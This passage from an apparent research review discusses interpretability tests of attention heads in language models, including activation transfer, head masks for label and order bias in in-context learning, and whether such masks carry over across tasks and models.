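Quirke tested heads in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. One head in Qwen2.5-7B passed the first three tests for clock times. Restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. When Quirke moved its output from a prompt about adding hours to one about subtracting them, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21 nats. But a control transfer, in which both prompts asked for the same operation, raised it by 1.34 nats. The head's output carried some information about the prompt, but apparently not which operation it asked for.

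In the main results, eight heads or sets of heads passed the first three tests but failed the fourth. In five, the transfer had almost no effect or moved the answer the wrong way. In the other three, including the clock-time head, the controls moved the answer about as much as the transfer did. Quirke ran the full test on only about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and task, and most of these transfer results have no confidence intervals. A failed transfer also doesn't show that the information is absent, since several heads might carry it jointly.

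None of the eight claims concerned in-context learning. The prompts asked direct questions, and demonstrations appeared only in a check that the method could detect a transferable state. A function vector computed from worked examples raised success on an underspecified comparison task from 27% to 80%, but it could not override a prompt that explicitly asked for the opposite comparison.

The study is therefore not evidence against readers, brakes or recency heads, but its fourth test could be adapted to them. If a head favours the last label, copying its output from a prompt that ends with a foo demonstration into a different prompt should push the model's answer towards foo, even when the second prompt ends with bar. Output copied from a third prompt, with different sentences but bar last, would serve as the control.

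### When a mask should work elsewhere

A mask that works on one task may work only partly on another. On TREC, the question-sorting task, Zhou and colleagues' fixed mask of eight heads gave only about 60% of the improvement from masks fitted to that task. Gao and Gao's results suggest that the type of label matters too. To account for meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food", they had to add 110 heads to the circuit they had found with arbitrary labels.

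The order of the demonstrations used to choose the mask is a further problem. Suppose one group of components adds 0.6 nats to whichever label comes last, a second always adds 1.0 to foo, and a third always adds 0.6 to bar. The table shows the model's overall preference for foo, in nats:

| Components masked | Foo demonstration last | Bar demonstration last |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Those that always favour foo | 0 | −1.2 |
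| Those that favour the last label | +0.4 | +0.4 |

A search for balanced labels that used only prompts ending with foo would select the mask in the second row over the one in the third. The second-row mask leaves the full 1.2-nat difference between orders and makes the bias worse when bar comes last. The third-row mask removes the order effect but scores worse in this search because a preference for foo remains. Anyone choosing a mask to reduce order sensitivity should therefore use several orders of each set of demonstrations, then test the mask on orders and demonstrations not used to choose it.

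A list of heads can carry over from one model to another only if the models are closely related. Gao and Gao applied the 189 heads from base Qwen3-4B to its instruction-tuned version. Keeping only those heads preserved 79% of the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, while keeping a random set preserved none. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models also have their five strongest brakes in the same positions. In unrelated models, heads in the same position don't correspond to each other, so only the selection method can carry over, and it may select heads with a different function. In Llama-3.2-3B, the heads that scored highest for copying repeated text held the readers back, and removing them raised the margin by about a nat.

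A convincing test would fix the mask, or the rule for choosing it, before looking at the new task or model. It would compare that mask with many random masks from the same layers and with one fitted to the new case. It should also vary the number of demonstrations, since removing the same 24 brakes in Llama gained 1.90 nats with twelve demonstrations but only 0.57 with six. If the mask reduces order sensitivity, and doesn't just correct a general preference for one label, reordering the same demonstrations should shift the margin less and change fewer answers.
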